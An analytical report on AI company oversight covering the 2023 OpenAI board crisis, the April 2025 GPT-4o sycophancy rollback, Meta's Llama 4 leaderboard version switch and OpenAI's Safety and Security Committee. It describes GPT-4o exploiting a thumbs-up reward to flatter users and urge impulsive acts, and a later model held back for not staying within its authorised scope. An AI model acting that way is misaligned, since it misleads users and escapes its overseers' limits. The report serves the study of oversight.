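The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had followed up on these suggestions, and he had not discussed doing so with the other directors. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He did not say that anything in the memo had turned out to be false.

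This damages the memo more than the rest of the directors' case. Toner didn't need Murati's screenshots to know how she had learned about ChatGPT, or what she had found when she asked for the DSB's approvals. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Those doubts may be enough to justify a dismissal, because directors depend on what the chief executive tells them to do their job. But if a board intends to rely instead on a list of proven lies, it has to check the list.

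Checking would have been risky because anyone the directors interviewed might have told Altman, who, in Sutskever's view, would have talked or manoeuvred his way out. An outside law firm could have interviewed a few witnesses in confidence and kept a record, although more people would still have known. The directors seem to have chosen secrecy over verification, and they later had little to show people who asked for proof.

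### The dismissal and the five days that followed

The directors told Altman of his dismissal on a video call while he was in Las Vegas for a motor race. OpenAI said publicly that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board, and that the board no longer had confidence in his ability to lead (O'Brien, 2023). The company gave no example of what he had said or left out. The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned as president the same day.

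Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, yet she testified that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The directors had apparently chosen a successor who did not want to replace him. Sutskever had also misjudged the staff, expecting that they would not "feel strongly either way".

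Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever said Toner replied that it would be consistent. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure this was not one of them. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard second-hand reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". In December 2023, Toner said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her into giving way (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

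Over the same weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side proposed it first. He was on a call about it with Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. He strongly opposed the merger but remembered the other directors being much more open to it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

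On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of Twitch. Then 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft if the directors did not resign. Those figures come from a personal blog, *Sam Altman* (digidai, 2026), but other accounts also put the number at 700 or more. Sutskever also signed in support of Altman's return, and testified that he did so to try to save the company.

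The two sides reached a deal on 21 November, and Altman returned the next day. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The deal did not give Altman and Brockman their board seats back.

### Whether a board can dismiss a chief executive whom the staff will follow

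Many people have concluded from these events that a board's power to dismiss the chief executive means little at an AI company. An AI laboratory depends mainly on its researchers and its access to computing power. Researchers can resign together, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, was ready to hire them. If they had left, the directors would have been in charge of a nonprofit with hardly anyone to carry out its mission. Altman had no legal protection from dismissal, as SpaceX's chief executive does through the company's share structure, but for those five days the staff's threat to leave had much the same effect.

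The evidence suggests that the staff were reacting to a dismissal nobody had explained to them. Even Murati, who knew more than almost anyone about the complaints, did not think the directors had justified it, so an engineer with one sentence to go on could hardly have been expected to side with them. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. If the directors had taken legal advice, prepared a statement with two or three documented examples and found a successor who wanted the job, they might have lost some staff but kept the company intact.

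Publishing examples might still have failed, and it would have exposed executives who had spoken in confidence and would have had to work for Altman again if he came back. Many employees also owned equity whose value depended on OpenAI's survival. Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had worried about losing his own equity, and he said he hadn't. Asked in the November 2026 interview why some 700 people had backed him, Altman credited a group that shared a mission. Employees had reason to sign the letter whether they cared about the mission or their shares, so their signatures don't show which motivated them.

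The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could use it only if staff and investors accepted their reasons. A board therefore needs accurate information to decide whether to dismiss a chief executive, and it needs that information in a form it can show to other people if the decision is to last.

### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with executives and members of the old board. OpenAI announced the outcome in March 2024 and published a summary a few paragraphs long. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor and Summers's independence, but he felt too removed from the review to judge its integrity.

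According to that summary, the previous board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company. It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

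Both the old board and Altman could find support in the review's outcome. Taylor told reporters that the review had found a significant breakdown in trust and that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) and OODA Loop (2024). The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and restored his board seat.

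The summary contains no finding on whether Altman had been candid. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons, which confirms that the directors dismissed him because they believed he was not candid, but doesn't establish whether they were right. The conclusion that his conduct did not require removal doesn't establish that he had told the truth either, because a board may keep a chief executive who has misled it. The summary also includes nothing about the DSB's approvals, the India test or the Startup Fund. WilmerHale may have examined all of them, since it looked at management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board and others it identified itself.

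Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). The Decoder reported that they later complained that OpenAI had not shared the report inside or outside the company or explained how it had reached its conclusion. A company has legitimate reasons to keep such a report private, especially when witnesses have spoken in confidence and lawsuits are likely. But OpenAI could have published a finding on each main allegation without naming witnesses, and because it did not, outsiders have to take the new board's confidence in Altman on trust.

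After Toner's interview in May 2024, Taylor and another director publicly rejected her account, relying on WilmerHale's review. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, objected that they had missed the connection between candour and safety. He has a point, even if WilmerHale's finding is entirely correct and the former directors had no particular fear about a model when they voted. Two of the things those directors say Altman misreported or left out concerned safety reviews, and directors who cannot trust their chief executive have no good way of knowing whether they should worry about a model.

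Alongside the review, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, more board committees and an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors. Three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. Executives had passed their complaints to directors in secret, and the board had not known who owned the Startup Fund. The hotline and the conflicts policy address these problems fairly directly. OpenAI later added the Safety and Security Committee, whose chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the for-profit company's board meetings as an observer, according to Fortune (2025).

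### The 2026 trial

The jury in Musk's case heard most of the old board's complaints. Toner said the dismissal had no single cause and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour and of a "toxic culture" in which others had begun to copy his dishonesty. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written the memo. According to Reuters, he also testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence and had talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman.

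That last detail is hard to reconcile with Murati's testimony that she wanted Altman to remain. She may have discussed his removal without wanting it or, like Sutskever, changed her mind when the company seemed about to collapse. Either way, the directors had reason to ask her plainly, before they voted, whether she would support removing him.

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. He said he disagreed with the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He also argued that OpenAI's founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, and that Musk had sought such control. This was an effective reply to Musk, but it had little bearing on what Altman had told his directors in 2022 and 2023.

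Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said during the trial that the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). The jurors did not have to decide whom to believe, because on 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the judge could have disagreed, but she accepted the verdict and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026).

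The verdict therefore cleared OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of liability on Musk's claims without settling whether they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. Altman's dealings with the directors were part of the evidence, but Musk's claims were for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the jury was not asked whether Altman had misled the board. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. An appeal would probably concern the time limit first, and Fortune (2026) reported the judge's view that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury on that point.

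The trial improved the public record. Witnesses who had spoken only to journalists or to WilmerHale have now testified under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge their accounts. Sutskever's deposition shows how much such challenges can reveal. But no court has ruled on any of the five allegations, and no independent investigator has published a finding on them.

On The Verge's *Decoder* podcast in November 2026, the host, Nilay Patel, asked Toner whether she would vote the same way again. She answered "of course" and said the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She also said that things are already in a bad way if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and she argued for different structures that involve more people with more points of view. That argument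 does not depend on her account of Altman, because even an honest chief executive can misremember which features a safety committee approved, and directors would need some way to find out.

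## GPT-4o and Llama 4, April 2025: when internal test results gave the wrong picture

An honest chief executive can still mislead a board by passing on test results that are wrong. In April 2025, two companies released models that had looked better in testing than they turned out to be. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. Meta advertised Llama 4 with a score from a different version than the one the public could download. The public accounts of both episodes cover staff and executives, not directors, but board papers draw on the same kind of results.

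### What OpenAI changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It published two explanations soon afterwards. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company builds such an update. Staff test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

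The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

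Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains it as a model exploiting the quirks of its human raters instead of giving better answers. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

### Good results and a few uneasy testers

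Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model trained that way will probably do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations, including the two whose results favoured the launch, specifically tracked sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems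 such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the launch process.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A model that told unhappy users what they wanted to hear would easily pass them.

The only warning came from what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff spend time with each new model. Some of these testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

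OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few subjective objections. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, since testers sometimes dislike harmless changes and an impression that a model is "slightly off" is hard to defend against good metrics. But OpenAI could also have delayed for a few days, asked the testers for examples and built a quick test around them. In its two explanations, the company did not name the people who made the decision or say whether the testers' doubts reached senior executives or the Safety and Security Committee.

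### The rollback and the new rule

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that ChatGPT users noticed the change almost at once and shared screenshots of fawning replies. OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and feedback. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

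About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter explanation of 29 April. Their numbers must have helped them find the problem. They could also see one another's conversations, and a flattering reply that may please the person who gets it looks absurd next to dozens of others like it. The trial had reduced each user's experience to a rating.

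In that first explanation, OpenAI blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The second, on 2 May, dealt with the review process. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination (a model stating false things as fact), unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and let some volunteers try certain models earlier. It said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

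The rule on qualitative signals is the most important of these changes, because a tester can now object without first turning the objection into a number. But somebody still has to judge whether a particular doubt is serious enough, and OpenAI did not say who. If the people who want to launch make that judgment, they can follow the rule and reach the same decision as in April. OpenAI announced the changes within days of the rollback, so the two posts record what it promised but not what it later did. They are unusually frank, though, in admitting that OpenAI's own staff had doubts and that the company went ahead anyway.

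### How a chat leaderboard ranks models

Meta had released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Meta wrote in its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), that Maverick offered a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio", with "an experimental chat version" scoring 1417 on LMArena.

LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena and now goes by Arena, is a website where visitors compare AI models. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face harder opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that the site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings. It finds the set of ratings that best accounts for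 all the votes. On the usual scale, which comes from chess, a model A with rating $R_A$ should beat a model B with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes. The lower-rated model therefore still wins quite often, even when the gap is large.

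The rating measures which answers visitors prefer. Preference is somewhat related to quality, but visitors may not know whether an answer is correct, and they can prefer a long, cheerful, neatly formatted reply to a short, correct one.

### Two versions of Maverick

The experimental version of Maverick took second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the downloadable model found that it behaved quite differently. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, found the explanation in Meta's own announcement, which showed that the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. He called the move "Sneaky" in Interconnects' *Llama 4*.

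LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model had been customised to win human approval (quoted in Willison, 2025). It added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April. AiNews noted that this placed it below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

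The released model was fairly good, and its fall from 2nd to 32nd makes it sound worse than it was. The gaps between neighbouring models were often marginal, as The Decoder pointed out, so a modest difference in rating could lower a model by many places. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time, on a broader index that combines many benchmarks. Lambert himself thought the released version "quite smart" and preferred its tone.

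Meta had partly disclosed the difference. It called the version experimental in the announcement, and VentureBeat reported that a comparison on Meta's download site described it as "optimized for conversationality". But Meta had put that version's score in a sentence about the performance and cost of another model, so many readers understandably took 1417 to be the score of the model they could download.

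### Choosing the best of several noisy scores

Singh and colleagues also found that some developers could enter many versions of a model on the leaderboard under false names, look at the scores and publish only the one they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, against 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Including Arena's image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this in the paper.

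Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every score was measured honestly. Suppose a company enters five identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1300. Each rating is based on a limited number of votes, so chance moves it up or down by around ten points. The copies score 1288, 1296, 1301, 1303 and 1312. Their average is 1300, but the company publishes 1312. If the company entered the winning copy again and collected new votes, the new score would most likely be close to 1300, because the extra 12 points were luck. With 27 identical copies, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high.

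Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. A developer that could discard the lower score would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

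Their simulations are a less reliable guide to the size of the gain. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. Voting noise of around ten points is too small to produce either gain, so the versions would have to differ in how much visitors liked them.

If the versions do differ, picking the favourite is partly a legitimate way to find a better model. According to The Decoder, the leaderboard's operators defended private testing on this ground, arguing that it is good if testing helps developers give people what they prefer. They also denied favouring large companies. In Arena's reply, they said that any developer may enter as many private versions as the site has capacity for, and that they had helped Cohere test nine models before release. This reasonably answers the charge of unfair access but not the statistical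 objection, because the best of many scores is too high on average no matter how many companies can choose theirs.

Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private versions, so outsiders cannot tell whether 1417 was the highest of them, or how much of it came from luck in choosing among them. Regardless of luck, the main defect in Meta's claim was that the company advertised the score of a version it had not released.

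### LeCun's account and Meta's denial

A more serious accusation came from an anonymous forum post that circulated in the days after the launch. The post, supposedly by a Meta researcher, alleged that the company's leaders had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the model's training. A model trained that way can score well by remembering answers. VentureBeat described the post as unverified and noted that many readers doubted it was authentic.

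Ahmad Al-Dahle, who then led Meta's generative AI group, replied publicly that the claim was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users reported to other companies' services, which needed several days to get the new models running properly.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta after years as its chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and then "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization". Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*, also reported the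 remark about sidelining the organization.

LeCun's account does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can enter a different version of its model in each test without training any of them on the test questions. The leaderboard episode is one confirmed case of a special version, and LeCun's words suggest that Meta used special versions in other tests too.

It is hard to say how much further. LeCun had recently said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have learned about the benchmarks from colleagues. He was also starting his own AI company, considered language models a dead end, and openly criticized the man Meta had made his boss. As a senior figure, he was probably better placed to know how Zuckerberg reacted, but this is still one person's account.

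Even if LeCun is right about Zuckerberg's reaction, his published remarks don't show what Zuckerberg knew before the launch. Zuckerberg may have seen only the flattering figures, in which case staff had misinformed him and he would have passed the same figures to Meta's directors in good faith. Or he may have known about the special version and been angry about the public embarrassment.

### What Meta and the leaderboard changed

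Meta's visible response was to reorganise. According to Fortune (2025), it invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI in June 2025 and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Llama 4's disappointing performance was part of the background, as was Meta's wish to catch up with its competitors. The change of leaders did not itself set a rule about which test results staff may publish, though the new leaders may well be more careful. Fortune (2026) reported that when Meta released a later model, Muse Spark 1.1, in July 2026, it did not say how the model compared with the latest from OpenAI and Anthropic.

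The leaderboard's operators changed their rules, and by September 2025 LMArena's policy was to list only generally available models. Arena's policy, as updated in April 2026, allows scores for models shortly before their release, but the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

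This rule would have caught the switch between the two versions of Maverick. It would not by itself stop a company from testing 27 versions and releasing the one that scored highest by chance, because the released model would be identical to the one tested. Singh and colleagues had recommended limiting private versions, perhaps to three at a time, and permanently publishing every score.

### Measuring the wrong thing and reporting selectively

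Both companies had accurate numbers. The people in OpenAI's trial did like the new GPT-4o, and the experimental Maverick did score 1417. OpenAI had measured whether people liked the model's answers when they read them, and treated this as a sign that the answers were good for them. It had not set aside a better measurement. The people at Meta who entered the experimental version, however, knew that it was not the model the company was about to release.

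A director who asked OpenAI's staff for more data would probably have received more good news from the same tests. It would have been more useful to ask what the tests could not detect and whether anyone who had used the model disliked it. Selective reporting is easier to uncover than a gap in the tests, because the facts are already in the company's records. A director can ask how many versions staff tested, what each one scored, and whether the model in the report is the one being released. An internal auditor could check the answers without AI expertise. The same questions apply to any figure that a laboratory has picked from several, including estimates of how much AI speeds up its own research.

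The distinction becomes less clear once a company trains a model to do well on the measure. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings, and Meta tuned the experimental Maverick to please voters. In both cases the training raised a score for immediate approval and made that score less informative. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

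The public corrected both mistakes within days because anyone could use the models and compare them with the companies' claims. Directors cannot count on public correction when a test concerns an unreleased model or a dangerous ability that ordinary users would never try.

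## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: its powers, its information and its record

To find out what the tests of an unreleased model could have missed, a director has to ask people inside the company. At OpenAI this task falls mainly to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can stop a release. The committee's chair has testified that it has delayed models, but OpenAI has published little about what the committee sees or how it decides.

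### From advisory group to independent committee

OpenAI's board set up the committee in May 2024, six months after it dismissed and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Carrier Management (2024) reported that directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman would help lead it and that it would make recommendations to the full board. Altman was also a member, so he was helping to advise the board on safety decisions that he and his staff had made.

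The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes, then recommended independent oversight. The board agreed, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general.

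Company leaders were now to brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee had already reviewed o1, which OpenAI launched that month, examining both the test results and the criteria for judging the model fit to launch. Reviewing the criteria is important because a committee that saw only results would have found nothing wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, since none of the tests tracked flattery.

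OpenAI at first said that the committee would hold the power to delay a release "along with the full board", which left unclear whether the committee could act alone. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the power as the committee's own.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

The committee's powers gained legal backing when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California, so the company could restructure only if neither state objected. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that plan after the two attorneys general intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The commitments they obtained appear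 in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in a statement Delaware issued a day later.

Under these agreements, the SSC can review safety and security practices across OpenAI, in both the development and the release of models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. A committee with these powers could have stopped the launch at the hypothetical laboratory in the first section solely because it did not trust the 8% result.

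The committee's authority over development probably covers stopping a training run or an internal test, but the memorandum does not expressly mention either. Because models can do harm before release, it would be better if the memorandum were explicit.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). But OpenAI now owes these commitments to two states. It must notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the memorandum.

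### Decisions in which only the mission counts

OpenAI Group PBC's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This removes the duty to balance interests that directors of a public benefit corporation normally have. A director who votes to hold back a model can therefore cite the certificate if an investor complains about lost revenue.

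The rule does not always favour caution, however. An executive can sincerely argue that humanity will benefit only if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors, and that staying ahead takes money. Revenue then counts again, as a means to the mission. The rule also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. The size of a testing budget affects safety, for example, but management could treat it as an ordinary business matter.

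OpenAI has not said publicly where it draws that line, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates that has followed the restructuring closely and criticises much of it. The documents that define the committee's powers in detail are also not public. They include a board resolution of 15 September 2024 listing the committee's authorities, and a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

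The word "effective" could mean that a release needs the committee's consent, or only that the committee can object. In the first case, missing information holds up the launch until somebody supplies it. In the second, the launch goes ahead unless part-time directors notice a problem in time. Kolter has referred to a "final review" of models, which suggests that the committee examines at least some before launch, but only the contract could show what happens to a launch if the committee says nothing.

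OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, so he should know the answer. But Bonta depends on OpenAI for information much as the directors do. His office agreed not to object while "solely relying" on what the company had told it, provided OpenAI had left out no material facts. He meets senior managers quarterly and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but the memorandum provides for those experts only to review major changes such as a sale of control, not to check safety tests.

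Critics disagreed about how useful the agreements were. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) described the outcome as still contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

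### How a safety finding reaches the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Models at the "High" level need strong safeguards before release, and models at the "Critical" level also need them during development.

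Before a release, staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed one of these levels and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews both reports. It judges how much risk remains and advises management on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI explained when it updated the framework. Management may accept or reject that advice, and the SSC oversees management's decision.

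The experts therefore advise the executives, who brief the directors. If management overrules the SAG, the executives who did so may also be the ones who explain the disagreement to the committee. A careful director would ask to read the SAG's original advice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says more loosely that determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and that the SSC oversees them. This leaves open whether the SAG considers every case, though the wording may just be casual.

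The committee does have other sources of information. OpenAI promised it regular reports on technical assessments and on how models behave after release, and regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. As an observer of the PBC's board and its committees, Kolter receives whatever the directors regularly receive and any other safety information they are sent.

Kolter has access to the PBC board's papers, so he knows no less than its directors, but that doesn't help if management hasn't told either board about something. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the incidents that led up to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, although OpenAI has said that the committee oversees its investigation of the breach. Employees can also write to the committee directly, as three dismissed researchers did in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe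 on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni).

A clause in the California memorandum could give the committee more independence. The PBC must give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models, research and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could probably use this clause, through that board, to have someone repeat a test or read the original logs. It is not publicly known whether it ever has.

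### The delays Kolter described

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He testified about delays at the Musk trial in May 2026. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and had delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He also said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

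Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases, and it weakens Weissman's objection. He had some reason to present his own committee favourably, but he was under oath and describing events he had taken part in. He did not identify the models, or say how long the delays lasted or what had worried the committee, so a delay could have been a three-day wait for a missing table or a two-month wait for better safeguards.

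The lack of pushback from management is also hard to interpret. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for things that management was willing to give. The requests for data are more encouraging, because they suggest that directors found their briefings incomplete.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing Critical safeguards

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. At this level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 version specified none, and OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level.

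In August 2026 OpenAI made a preliminary finding that Astra might be at the Critical level and paused some of the model's training and testing. On 18 August it promised new safeguards and a revised framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and designated Astra Critical at the start of September. AFP reported that the company began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. That day, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI still had not updated the framework.

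The safeguards OpenAI listed for Astra included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and more monitoring. OpenAI could argue that these safeguards satisfied the framework, which requires the company to have specified safeguards but does not clearly require it to have published them. It could also argue that rules written in early 2025, before anyone had seen such a model, would have been largely guesswork.

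The coalition replies that OpenAI was improvising. That criticism has force even if every measure was sound, because people who write a standard while a valuable model awaits release have an incentive to write one that the model can meet. The SSC's work was also harder because the directors could ask whether management's safeguards seemed sensible but had no earlier standard to compare them with.

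OpenAI has since accepted part of the argument. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework for this.

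It is unclear whether the SSC formally approved Astra's release. If its approval right worked as the California memorandum describes, the committee could have stopped the release but did not. Without a published decision, outsiders can't tell whether the directors examined the safeguards and were satisfied or relied on management's assurance.

The public record is similarly unclear on whether management, the SSC or the full board decided to hold back the successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had held the model back. The bad test results evidently reached someone with the authority to act on them. But if management decided alone, the episode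 is evidence of management's caution and reveals little about the committee.

### Two safety frameworks, only one with legal force

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The coalition Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and points out that SB 53 penalises OpenAI for breaking the newer policy, which lacks several of the older one's commitments. The missing commitments include the halt at the Critical level and the SAG's responsibility for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

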